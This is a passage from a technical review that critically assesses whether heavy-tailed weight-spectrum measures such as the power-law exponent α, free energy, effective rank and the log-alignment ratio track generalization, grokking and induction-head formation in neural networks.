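| Test error | Lowest where κ/β crosses the optimum | Falls as κ rises |

For ResNet50, the reported correlations with test error are 0.927 and 0.984. The first appears to be for the free energy computed directly from the weights and the second for its theoretical limit under the HTMP law, although the same passage covers both image datasets. For Pythia, the figures are 0.986 and 0.965, which could refer to the two versions of the free energy or to the two models.

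The ResNet50 result is weaker than it looks because Wilson and colleagues chose c after training, setting it to the reciprocal of the mean eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error. Heaviness is optimal when the mean eigenvalue equals 1/c, so it was bound to cross its optimum at about that epoch. As κ hardly changed, the free energy was also bound to reach its minimum near there, and any curve with its minimum in the right place will correlate well with a U-shaped test error. When they recomputed c at every epoch, the correlation for image models became very poor. They list the need to tune c after training as a limitation, and it means that nobody could have used the method to decide when to stop these runs.

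Both choices of c worked for Pythia, so this objection doesn't apply there. With the mean eigenvalue steady near 1/c, the falling free energy means that the eigenvalues in Pythia's final-layer spectra became more equal as the models improved. This doesn't rule out a simultaneous fall in α, which describes only the tail, but it isn't the pattern suggested by the usual reading of α, that heavier tails mean better models.

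The results for other layers are mixed. In ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, every layer's free energy had a correlation above 0.9 with model quality after epoch 20. In the Pythia models, most of the matrices labelled "dense" also correlated well with quality, but the query–key weights of Pythia-12B had a strong correlation in the wrong direction in most layers. When a measure works equally well in every layer, a likely explanation is a change common to all layers, such as a gradual change in weight size.

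Wilson and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels, so the images contained no information about their labels. On new images, the best possible network would give every class a probability of 10%. The free energy still followed the test loss, with a correlation of 0.819. They see this as a sign that the method applies widely, but it also means that the free energy can closely follow the test loss when the network has learned nothing that generalizes.

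### Why two drifting curves correlate

Most quantities in a training run drift in one direction, so any two of them will correlate. Suppose two curves each consist of a straight downward trend plus random noise, and the noise is independent between the curves. If the trend contributes s times as much spread as the noise in both curves, their correlation is s²/(s² + 1). At s = 5 that is 0.96, about the level reported for Pythia, although the curves share only a downward trend. The problem is worse for rank correlations, because any two curves that only fall have a rank correlation of exactly 1.

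Saving more checkpoints doesn't help, because neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent observations. Even two independent random walks, which have no built-in trend, typically have a correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative.

One remedy is to detrend α and the loss, for instance by fitting a smooth function of the training step to each, and then correlate the residuals. Another is to correlate their changes between checkpoints, which tests whether the loss falls faster than usual when α does. Both methods remove most of the signal but keep the noise, so they need an exponent with small fitting errors. Finding no correlation for a single attention head, where the error in α can be 0.35, would be weak evidence that α and the loss are unrelated.

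Comparing seeds is a stronger test. If researchers train ten copies of a model that differ only in their random seed and measure them all at the same step, the time trend can't contribute to the correlation between α and test loss. With ten copies, a correlation beyond about 0.63 in either direction would be significant at the 5% level. Wilson and colleagues trained each ResNet three times, which raises the threshold to 0.997. Controlling for training loss would turn this comparison into the added-information test.

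Runs in which quality gets worse late in training can also help show whether the exponent tracks quality or only training time, because quality falls while training time keeps increasing. Prakash and Martin report one such run, in which test accuracy collapsed long after grokking.

### Subtracting a baseline run

Shehper and Vaswani (2026) come closer to this standard in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, using a measure that includes activations as well as weights. They trained ten language models with 3 billion parameters each, using two optimizers, Adam and Muon, and five datasets of between 200 million and 100 billion tokens. Every model trained on 2 billion tokens in total, so those with small datasets saw the same text repeatedly and began to overfit.

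The log-alignment ratio (LAR) measures how strongly a matrix amplifies the inputs it actually receives. For a matrix W with n inputs and a batch of activations X, it is

LAR = log_n [‖WX‖ / (‖W‖ · ‖X‖)],

where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size of the entries. Let p_i be the share of the total squared singular values that belongs to direction i, and q_i the share of the activations' squared length along that direction. The same quantity is then 1 + ½ log_n(Σ p_i q_i). It is about 0.5 when weights and activations are unrelated, and 1 when both lie along a single shared direction. If both are spread evenly over the same 64 directions of a matrix with 4,096 inputs, it is 0.75.

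Shehper and Vaswani measured the LAR of the unembedding matrix, the final layer that turns activations into token predictions. In the runs on 100 billion tokens, which didn't overfit, the LAR rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.676 with Adam and 0.688 with Muon, then slowly declined. They subtracted the other runs' LAR from this baseline at the same step. The difference had a similar shape to the generalization gap (validation loss minus training loss).

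The subtraction removes whatever all runs with the same optimizer have in common, including the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps. It doesn't remove every trend, because in a run that overfits, both the difference and the gap grow with time. Comparing datasets at a fixed stage avoids that problem. The table shows how much the LAR fell between steps 4,001 and 5,000.

| Tokens in dataset | Adam: fall in LAR | Adam: overfits by the end | Muon: fall in LAR | Muon: overfits by the end |
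|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.0007 | No | 0.0030 | No |
| 1.6 billion | 0.0011 | No | 0.0022 | No |
| 800 million | 0.0012 | No | 0.0041 | Yes |
| 400 million | 0.0031 | Yes | 0.0123 | Yes |
| 200 million | 0.0103 | Yes | 0.0221 | Yes |

With each optimizer, the exponent fell fastest in the runs that overfitted. But each combination had only one run, and Shehper and Vaswani call their evidence correlational, since they didn't test whether preventing the decline would prevent overfitting.

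Measures that use only the weights did worse on the same runs. The stable rank of the unembedding matrix was about 15 to 20 and didn't separate the runs that overfitted from the others. The effective rank separated them under Muon but only slightly under Adam. This is because, under Adam, the largest singular value's share of the total grew for every dataset size, whether or not the model overfitted, and only the activations moved away from that value's singular direction. Shehper and Vaswani didn't fit α, but α also depends only on the singular values, so it would probably have missed most of this change.

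They also trained small transformers on 12 algebraic tasks of the kind used to study grokking. The LAR was lowest when a model had memorized its training examples, higher at grokking and highest at the end of training. If weights and activations share k equally important directions, then k = n^(2(1 − LAR)). For these models, with n = 128, an LAR of 0.65 corresponds to about 30 directions and 0.72 to about 15. At the end of training, this estimate of k was typically within three to five of the number of directions that explained 95% of the variance in the activations. At memorization it was typically off by about 25, because the activations were spread over many more directions than the estimate.

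Even the LAR isn't a general measure of quality. In a 100-billion-token run, Shehper and Vaswani kept the learning rate constant after warmup instead of gradually lowering it. The final loss was clearly worse (1.80 rather than 1.75), but the LAR curve hardly changed.

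## Does the exponent mark grokking?

The most direct claim that α marks a learning event rests on two small networks trained long past grokking. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) tracked α in a digit classifier that memorized its training data, generalized, and later lost much of its ability to generalize. In February 2026, they revised the analysis and added a transformer that learned modular addition. In both networks, α fell between memorization and peak test accuracy. When test accuracy later dropped, α kept falling in the classifier but rose in the transformer.

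### A thousand digits, ten million steps

The classifier has three fully connected layers, with 200 units in each hidden layer. It was trained on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 for each digit, using AdamW and squared error, with no weight decay in the main experiment. At 200 images per update, ten million updates are two million passes through the data.

Test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and had fallen to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this late collapse "anti-grokking". They describe it in their abstract as a return to chance, although guessing among ten digits would give only 10% accuracy.

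The table gives their figures near the end of each stage, including the number of correlation traps, which are outlying eigenvalues that remain after a matrix's entries are shuffled.

| | Memorization (about 100,000 steps) | Peak test accuracy (about 1 million) | Collapse (about 10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, first layer | 5.0 ± 0.7 | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| α, second layer | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
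| α, average of both | 4.0 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| Traps with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Traps with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The change in α is much clearer in the collapse than in grokking. Between memorization and peak accuracy, the average α fell by 1.1, less than twice the combined error of about 0.6. The second layer's α fell from 2.9 to 2.3, a change smaller than its error. In the collapse, the average fell by another 1.8, five times the combined error.

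It isn't clear how many runs these errors cover. The caption of the α table mentions various seeds, but the list of settings gives only one, seed 0. In a May 2026 follow-up, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin report that the order of the stages and the late appearance of traps held across seeds. They don't give the number of runs or the result of each one.

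The first layer's final α of 0.9 is also odd. The standard maximum-likelihood formula always gives a value above 1, because a power law with an exponent of 1 or less can't be normalized over an unlimited range. WeightWatcher can set an upper limit on the tail, which would allow values below 1, but the layer's spectrum is then probably far from a simple power-law tail.

### How shuffling reveals a trap

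Martin and Hinrichs define traps through a test on a shuffled copy of the matrix. WeightWatcher carries it out in three steps.

1. Permute all the entries of W at random, keeping the matrix the same shape.
2. Compute the spectrum of the shuffled matrix and fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to its bulk.
3. Count the eigenvalues that lie beyond the upper edge by more than its normal random fluctuation.

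Without the learned correlations, the spectrum should end at the Marchenko–Pastur edge. An eigenvalue beyond that edge can come from a shift in the mean weight or from a few very large weights.

A single large entry can create a trap, because a matrix's largest singular value is at least as large as the absolute value of any entry. In an N × M matrix of random entries with standard deviation σ, the largest singular value is about σ(√N + √M), and Prakash and Martin prove that any entry whose absolute value exceeds this limit guarantees a trap. The classifier's first layer has 784 inputs and 200 outputs, so its limit is about 7 if the standard deviation of its ordinary weights stayed near the initial 0.165. One entry reached −14.78 during the collapse. In the second layer, the most extreme entry was −4.68, about half of that layer's limit in absolute value. Traps can also form without an entry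 above the limit, and in the follow-up Prakash and Martin attribute most traps to several moderately large entries.

A trap can distort the fit of α. Martin notes that a trap can contribute to an apparent α below 2, but that a smooth heavy tail can also produce an α below 2 without one. The final average of 1.1 could therefore reflect excessive correlations, a few extreme weights, or both. Refitting α after removing the extreme weights would help separate these effects.

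### Is α near 2 at the peak, and does it give a warning?

Prakash and Martin list an average α of 2.9 ± 0.2 at peak test accuracy in their table, although they write that it is about 2, the value HTSR predicts. The difference from 2 is more than four times the error. In a variant with rescaled weights, the average during the high-accuracy stage was 2.68. Only the second layer of the main run, at 2.3 ± 0.2, is reasonably close to 2.

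Any curve that falls from 4.0 to 1.1 must pass through 2. If α fell evenly on a logarithmic time axis after the peak, it reached 2 at about three million steps, when test accuracy was already declining. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that α reached 2 only late in this run. They attribute the delay to the small dataset and argue that traps had begun to harm the network by then. Even if they are right, α was not at its supposed ideal value of 2 when the network performed best.

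The claim that α gives an early warning has a similar problem. Prakash and Martin wrote in 2025 that its fall below 2 "directly precedes and coincides with" the drop in test accuracy. In February 2026, they placed the fall just after the drop, which would mean α only confirms a collapse that has already started, yet the same discussion still calls it an early warning. Martin replots the experiment in a later paper and agrees that α crosses 2 after the drop, which he attributes to traps distorting the fits.

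The timing of grokking is also uncertain. Both papers date the sharp early drop in α to between 10,000 and 100,000 steps and say that it coincides with grokking. But they also describe training accuracy levelling off in that period and test accuracy rising rapidly only after about 100,000 steps. If those dates are right, the sharpest drop in α accompanied memorization. The rescaled variant doesn't resolve this, because training accuracy rose from 73% to 100% between its first two stages while test accuracy rose from 49% to 89%.

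α became less important from one paper to the next. In 2025 it was the main signal, and Prakash and Martin claimed that it distinguished all three stages by itself. By February 2026 it was secondary to traps, and the May follow-up reports no α values at all.

The trap counts also differ between versions. The table in the 2025 version lists one trap in each layer at peak accuracy without weight decay, although the text says there were none before the collapse. The February version lists zero, but shows a second-layer spectrum with one large trap "right before collapse". If a trap was present before accuracy fell, it was not enough by itself to damage the network, but it could serve as a warning.

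### Weight decay and the harm done by traps

With a weight decay of 0.01, the classifier did not collapse. Its test accuracy fell slightly from its peak and then stayed nearly level for a long time, while the average α levelled off near 2. This is the best evidence in the MNIST experiments that α follows generalization and not just the number of steps, since both curves were flat while training continued.

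Weight decay also shrinks the weights directly. At this learning rate, about every 140,000 steps it would halve a weight that received no other updates. It therefore limits the extreme entries that cause traps, regardless of what the network has learned. The comparison shows that weight decay affects α, traps and the collapse, but it can't show which of them causes another.

Grokking didn't require weight decay in these runs. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a statistical model, where weight decay can change the grokking delay or keep the model from reaching a given test accuracy.

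The number of traps is a poor guide to the size of the collapse. The second layer ended with one trap whether or not the network used weight decay. In the first layer, the difference between 7.5 ± 5.6 and 2 traps is about as large as the error.

The follow-up gives more direct evidence that some traps affect behaviour. During the collapse, the classifier assigned many test digits to class 5. When Prakash and Martin replaced one first-layer trap direction with a matched random vector, this bias became much weaker. But removing most traps either lowered test accuracy further or had little effect. Prakash and Martin also call a trap "harmful" if removing it hurts accuracy, so the label doesn't mean that the trap caused the collapse.

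They also trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model to combine pairs of invented facts. Traps again appeared as its test accuracy began to fall, making this the third task to show that result. The experiment adds no evidence about α.

In the February paper, Prakash and Martin report that OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have unusually many layers with α below 2. They suggest that this may hurt the models' performance, but offer no performance tests. These models could be overfitted in some way, or an α below 2 may be an unreliable sign of overfitting.

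### Why α rises in modular addition

The second network is a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Its training accuracy was perfect in all three stages, but its average test accuracy rose from 40% to 97%, then fell to 68%. The exponents moved in the opposite direction to test accuracy.

| Matrix | α, memorization | α, peak | α, collapse | Traps in collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.81 | 1.92 | 3.57 | 7 |
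| Query | 4.04 | 2.86 | 3.17 | 3 |
| Key | 3.99 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 5 |
| Value | 4.66 | 1.56 | 3.87 | 3 |
| Attention output | 3.85 | 1.57 | 4.04 | 4 |
| Feed-forward input | 4.99 | 1.71 | 4.74 | 5 |
| Feed-forward output | 5.22 | 2.17 | 5.03 | 7 |
| Unembedding | 3.27 | 2.37 | 3.53 | 5 |
| Average | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 | 4.9 |

At the peak, four of the eight matrices had an α below 2, in the range that HTSR associates with overfitting, although the average of 2.02 looks like a success for HTSR. Prakash and Martin write that selected layers had an α below 2 in the collapse, but their table shows none below 2 in that stage.

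They give several reasons to distrust these fits. In the embedding, the whole spectrum looks like a power law, with an exponent well below 2, so the separately fitted tail has no natural starting point. At peak accuracy, many layers had only one or a few very large eigenvalues instead of a full tail. During the collapse, many layers also had several traps, more eigenvalues near zero than expected, and sometimes more than one power-law section. A search for the cutoff can land in a different part of such a spectrum at each stage.

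According to Prakash and Martin, α rises because the tail shrinks when traps appear, which pushes the fit towards a larger exponent. They interpret the collapse as catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses something it had learned.

Their Fourier measurements suggest that part of the rise in α may be real. The network adds numbers using wave frequencies, and the six strongest held 28% of the embedding's Fourier power during memorization, 89% at peak accuracy and 12% during the collapse. An embedding built from a few frequencies has a few strong directions, which makes its spectrum uneven. When the power spreads over many frequencies, the spectrum can become more even and α can rise. The embedding's α was 2.81, 1.92 and 3.57 in the same three stages, which fits this account, but three stages of one network are weak evidence.

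The attention keys changed in a similar way. For the first number in each sum, their six strongest frequencies held 99% of the power at the peak and 14% in the collapse, so most of the power had moved elsewhere. Prakash and Martin instead describe the late keys as tightly concentrated on the task's frequencies.

The modular addition run also conflicts with their view that an exponent far below 2 across a whole spectrum means strong overfitting. At its peak, the network answered 97% of unseen sums correctly. They call its solution "rule-based memorization", but learning a rule that works on unseen sums is usually called generalization.

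### Rank compression in grokking

Mehendale and Chopra's *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (October 2026) has much better data on the timing of spectral changes, although it measures effective rank instead of α. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. Of the 30 runs with their main settings, 29 grokked, which they define as reaching 95% test accuracy.

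Each of these 29 networks fitted its training data within 250 steps, but they grokked anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the feed-forward input matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after grokking, whether grokking was early or late. The correlation between the step of grokking and the step of fastest decline was 0.99. If the drop in rank had followed memorization or the step count, it would have come at about the same step in every run.

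The effective rank also fell earlier, for a reason unrelated to grokking. Strong weight decay shrank the initial random weights to 2% of their size by step 4,000, and this alone lowered the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured compression only after that step. A curve of α from the same runs might need a similar exclusion, because losing the random weights could also change the tail of the spectrum.

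When the later compression began, test accuracy already averaged 34% and had passed 10% in 28 of the 29 runs, so the compression was not an early warning of grokking. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) also found that effective rank tracked accuracy in 20 transformer runs with five levels of weight decay.

To test whether low rank causes grokking, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of one matrix from the start of training. They wrote the matrix as a product AB, where the number of columns in A sets the maximum rank. Writing a matrix as a product changes how it trains even without a rank limit, so they compared the rank-limited networks with a control that used the same product at full rank. They ran each setting five times, and the average grokking step includes only the runs that grokked.

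| Maximum rank | Feed-forward input: grokked | Average step | Embedding: grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished solution needs only about 13 directions in the feed-forward input matrix and 8 in the embedding, so it fits within a rank limit of 16. Even so, such limits generally made grokking less reliable. With five runs per setting, the details are noisy, as the embedding results at ranks 32 and 24 show, but there is no sign that low rank helps.

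The control matters even more in a second network, which has a single hidden layer. Splitting its first matrix without limiting the rank, as the control does, moved grokking from about step 12,500 to step 1,700. With the rank limited to 64, grokking came at step 2,450. This is later than in the control but much earlier than in the original network, so without the control, low rank would have seemed to speed up grokking.

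Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause. Their experiments show that imposing low rank early doesn't make grokking happen sooner, but they don't show what would happen if a network had to keep a high rank during the transition. Compression at that point could still contribute to grokking.

In the simple network, the spectrum kept changing long after grokking because of an optimizer setting. AdamW divides each update by a running measure of gradient size plus a small constant, ε. Late in training, the gradients were so small that ε controlled the step size. Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 with different values of ε. The first layer's effective rank ended at 117.8 with ε = 10⁻⁶, 104.8 with 10⁻⁸ and 94.7 with 10⁻⁹. Test accuracy was 100% in all three runs.

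Prakash and Martin also trained their digit classifier with squared error and AdamW with ε = 10⁻⁸, and they continued for millions of steps after it had fit its data. Some of the late fall in its α could have the same cause. Repeating the run with a larger ε would test this.

### The four tests

Effective rank does better than α on the timing test of whether a measure shifts when the mechanism forms. Its steepest fall comes soon after grokking, which is too late to mark the formation of the circuit. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, a loss computed from only the circuit's main frequencies had completed half of its fall about 2,000 steps before grokking. Effective rank fell most steeply roughly 2,900 steps after that halfway point. For α, the dates in the MNIST experiment are inconsistent, so even the order of events is unclear.

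The location test, which checks whether α shifts only in the matrices that implement the mechanism, is hard to apply here. In the modular addition network, α fell in all eight matrices and later rose in all eight. A circuit in a one-layer transformer can use most of those matrices, so there is no obvious unaffected matrix for comparison. In the digit classifier, nobody has identified the mechanism behind generalization, so we don't know which matrices should shift.

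The prevention test requires networks that memorize but never grok. Prakash and Martin have no such control for α. In Mehendale and Chopra's seven such transformers, effective rank fell by 15% to 23% after step 4,000, compared with about 60% in those that grokked. Six of the seven used weaker weight decay, which could itself make the rank fall less, so only one closely matches the transformers that grokked. When they trained the simple network on random labels, effective rank fell by about 1%, compared with 10% in the networks that grokked.

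The modular addition run gives mixed evidence on whether α adds information to step count and training accuracy. α rose late in training, so it doesn't simply track the step count. But it averaged 4.10 during memorization and 3.89 in the collapse, so someone who saw only α and the perfect training accuracy could not tell the two stages apart. Mehendale and Chopra compared networks at the same step, after all of them had fitted their training data. Before grokking, a network that later grokked had about as many strong directions as the run with the same settings that never grokked. After grokking, it had far fewer, so effective rank does add information to step count and training accuracy. Prakash and Martin's tables give α only by stage, so the same comparison isn't possible for α.

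## Does the exponent mark the formation of induction heads?

Induction heads should be a fairer test of α than grokking, because researchers can date their formation and identify the heads involved. However, no published study appears to have compared α with induction scores head by head. The closest evidence concerns other measures, such as the stable rank of a head's weights and the spectrum of its activations. That evidence and some arithmetic on how a new mechanism could change a spectrum give little reason to expect a distinctive dip in α.

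### Early formation, in a crowded period

To score a head for induction, researchers feed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. At each token in the second half, they measure how strongly the head attends to the token that came right after the first occurrence. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tracked this score across eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, appeared around step 16,000.

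In the two smaller Pythia models that Li followed, induction behaviour emerged in the same window as the previous-token head, between steps 512 and 1,000. The date depends on the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the step at which the induction score starts to rise:

step ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

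where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. Model size made no significant difference. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives about step 390.

Many other things change in Pythia at about the same time. The learning rate warms up until about step 1,430. The feed-forward spectra that Conjecture plotted had taken their lasting shape by step 1,000. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) places a phase change between steps 256 and 512 in how Pythia-1.4B processes text. Timing alone therefore couldn't link a dip in α near step 1,000 to induction heads.

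Olsson and colleagues also caution that the abrupt change they observed might be the point at which a model learns to pass information from one layer to the next, which would enable induction heads and any other mechanism that needs two layers. Even if α always dipped when induction heads formed, the dip could therefore come from this broader change rather than from the induction heads themselves.

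The date for function-vector heads, step 16,000, has the same weakness. It is rough because there were only eight checkpoints. Conjecture saw the distribution of query, key and value weights change abruptly near step 20,000.

### One growing direction barely moves α

Suppose a layer has 100 tail eigenvalues and a fitted α of 3. The logarithms in the maximum-likelihood formula then sum to 50, because 1 + 100/50 = 3. If a mechanism makes the largest eigenvalue ten times bigger while the cutoff stays fixed, the sum grows by ln 10, or 2.30, and α falls to 1 + 100/52.3, about 2.91. This change is less than half the standard error, which is 0.2 at α = 3.

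The stable rank reacts very differently because it divides by the largest eigenvalue. The table compares the two measures, both computed from the tail alone, with the eigenvalues set to their expected sizes for α = 3.

| Eigenvalues that grow tenfold | α | Stable rank of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 18.6 |
| The largest | 2.91 | 2.8 |
| The ten largest | 2.37 | 6.4 |
| All 100 | 1.36 | 18.6 |

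The last row reflects the fixed cutoff. A cutoff at a fixed fraction of the spectrum would leave α at 3.

For small changes, α shifts by about −(α − 1)²G/n, where n is the number of tail eigenvalues and G is the total growth in their logarithms. About six directions would have to grow tenfold to lower α by 0.4, which is two standard errors. A shift of 0.09 between two saved matrices is still a real change, but α's ordinary drift early in training could easily hide it.

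Fitting one head at a time makes the effect larger. With 32 tail eigenvalues, the same tenfold growth lowers α from 3 to 2.75. The standard error also rises, to 0.35, so the change is still smaller than the error.

New directions can even raise α. At α = 3, the average logarithmic distance of tail eigenvalues from the cutoff is 0.5, equivalent to about 1.65 times the cutoff. If 20 eigenvalues rise from the bulk to 1.2 times the cutoff, the average distance falls and α increases to about 3.24. A mechanism that adds many moderately strong directions could therefore make the tail look lighter.

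### Does matching tokens take few directions or many?

An induction head has to recognize a repeated token whatever that token is. Its attention score should be high when the current token matches the one recorded at an earlier position, and low otherwise. A table of these scores, with one row and one column per token, would have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Such a table is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, whose singular values are all equal.

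A head has far fewer dimensions than a model has tokens, so it can only approximate this table. Suppose the head represents each token by a random vector of length 1 in k dimensions and scores a match by the dot product. A correct match scores 1. Among 1,000 wrong tokens, the highest score is typically about 0.99 for k = 4, 0.7 for k = 16 and 0.4 for k = 64. A head with only four directions would often confuse tokens, so reliable matching probably takes tens of directions.

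In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found nearly this structure in a small trained model. The model had two attention layers with one head each and learned to recall which label went with an item earlier in the prompt. In the second layer, matches between identical tokens dominated the attention scores.

They then analysed a simplified version of the model. In this version, 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training if all weights start at zero, the data have no preferred direction, and each update averages over the whole data distribution. In experiments, only three of the 19 became large, and those three formed an induction head. One of the three multiplies an identity block that matches the current item with the earlier one. As this number grows, the block's singular values all grow equally.

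A power law cannot describe eigenvalues that are all equal. If the cutoff is set at their common value, every logarithm in the maximum-likelihood formula is zero, so α is infinite. In this idealized case, the induction head forms without producing a heavy tail in the block that does the matching.

Natural text is less even, since some tokens and patterns are far more common than others. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) analyses a case in which the attention pattern to be learned has a power-law spectrum itself. Training recovers its directions progressively, which produces isolated outliers and, in some regimes, a power-law tail. A real induction head could lie anywhere between these two cases, and each predicts a different change:

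| Measure | A few strong directions | Many nearly equal directions |
|---|---|---|
| α of the head's own score matrix | Falls slightly | Stays about the same or rises |
| Stable rank of that matrix | Falls sharply | Stays high or rises |
| α of the whole layer's query or key matrix | Hardly changes | Can fall noticeably |

The last row concerns a matrix that combines all the heads in a layer. Suppose its tail has 512 eigenvalues with α = 3, and 64 of them, all from one head, become four times as large. α then falls to about 2.5, a drop much larger than its standard error of 0.09. Broad growth in one head could therefore lower α for the layer but leave it unchanged for that head, so researchers have to specify in advance which matrix they will use.

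### Which matrix does the mechanism fix?

Attention scores depend on the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K only through their product. If x_i and x_j are the vectors at two positions, the score between them is

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j.

If M is any invertible matrix with as many rows and columns as the head has dimensions, replacing W_K with MW_K and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_Q leaves every score the same, because M and its inverse cancel in the product. But the separate spectra can change a lot. For example, if a head has two dimensions and both matrices have singular values 1 and 1, an M that multiplies one dimension by 10 and the other by 0.1 changes the eigenvalues for each matrix to 100 and 0.01. The head attends exactly as before, so the mechanism doesn't determine the exponent of either matrix.

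It is better to fit the spectrum of the product W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, which these transformations leave unchanged. What the head attends to still doesn't fully determine this product, because adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change attention.

Exponents for W_QK also need their own scale, because the usual HTSR thresholds apply to single matrices rather than products. Weight decay favours pairs of W_Q and W_K with a small sum of squared weights. For a given product, that sum is smallest when each singular value is split equally between the two matrices. In a head balanced this way, each eigenvalue for W_QK is the square of one for W_Q, so α_Q = 2α_QK − 1. An α of 2 for W_QK then corresponds to 3 for W_Q.

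The rank of W_QK can't exceed the head dimension, so in Pythia-1.4B, W_QK has 2,048 rows and columns but at most 128 nonzero eigenvalues. If 64 of them make up the tail and α is 3, its standard error is 0.25.

Rotary position encoding, which Pythia and many other language models use, reduces the freedom in W_Q and W_K. It groups a head's dimensions into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance Δ between two tokens. The score becomes x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K x_j, where R(Δ) contains the rotations. M now cancels only if it commutes with R(Δ) at every distance. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) explains that this condition leaves M one rotation and one rescaling for each pair.

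*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that the number of free parameters then equals the head dimension, so a head with 128 dimensions has 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that attention with rotary encoding has no further symmetries of this kind. But rescaling the pairs by different amounts can still change the spectra of W_Q and W_K, so their exponents remain adjustable. Pythia's heads also have many more free parameters than this, because the model rotates only a quarter of each head's dimensions.

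With rotary encoding, W_QK alone determines the attention score only when the query and key are at the same position. A previous-token head could, in principle, use one fixed query direction and one fixed key direction, with the rotations producing the preference for the previous token. Its W_QK would have a single dominant singular value, while the induction head that depends on it would need many large ones. Forming the circuit could therefore affect the spectra of its two heads in opposite ways.

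Bento found that a number computed from the weights alone does track induction. For each head, ρ compares the part of the score matrix that changes with distance to W_QK itself:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Qᵀ(R(Δ) − I)W_K‖² / ‖W_QK‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and the distances are powers of two up to the context length. Across four finished models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, its rank correlation with the induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model all had low values, within the bottom 7% of heads in one model and the bottom 30% in another.

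Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary for induction, but a correlation cannot establish that. The result does show that the finished weights contain information about which heads perform induction, in how the weights line up with the rotating pairs. It is not evidence that α would also identify these heads, because changing the singular vectors can change ρ while leaving α exactly the same.

### Stable rank falls in most heads

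The most detailed record of single-head spectra is *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads*, a work in progress from 2026. It tracks W_QK for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B across 154 checkpoints. In each of the four heads it examines most closely, one singular value became dominant almost immediately. The spectrum then flattened as other singular values grew, and later narrowed again by an amount that varied between heads.

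In most heads, stable rank and spectral entropy dropped suddenly early in training, then partly recovered. In the layer shown in detail, the minimum usually came before step 20,000. The depth and timing of the drop varied between heads, even within the same layer, and a few heads never recovered.

Only a small minority of heads become strong induction heads. In the smaller Pythia-1B, for instance, three of 128 heads pass a strict induction test at the end of training. A drop in stable rank that most heads share is therefore too widespread to mark induction. An induction head might still differ from other heads in when or how far its stable rank falls, but the post leaves the connection between spectra and head function to future work, and it doesn't fit α.

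*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) found another regularity that doesn't depend on a particular head. In every model in the study, the stable rank of the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. The level at which it settled depended on the optimizer, and Muon kept these spectra two to three times flatter than AdamW did.

It's also doubtful whether α describes these spectra well. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an earlier post in the same series as the Pythia-1.4B work, reports that only a minority of heads in fully trained GPT-2 have tails that resemble a power law. These heads are mainly in the earliest layers, and the first layer can't contain an ordinary induction head. For most heads, the largest nonzero eigenvalue is only about four times the smallest, so there is little range for a tail to span.

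Borodin and colleagues saw power-law tails only beginning to form in the heads of OLMo 2 models trained on 20 billion tokens. Induction heads in Pythia form earlier, at around 2 billion tokens. The models and training schedules differ, but if Pythia's heads develop similarly, α would be hardest to interpret just when the induction heads form.

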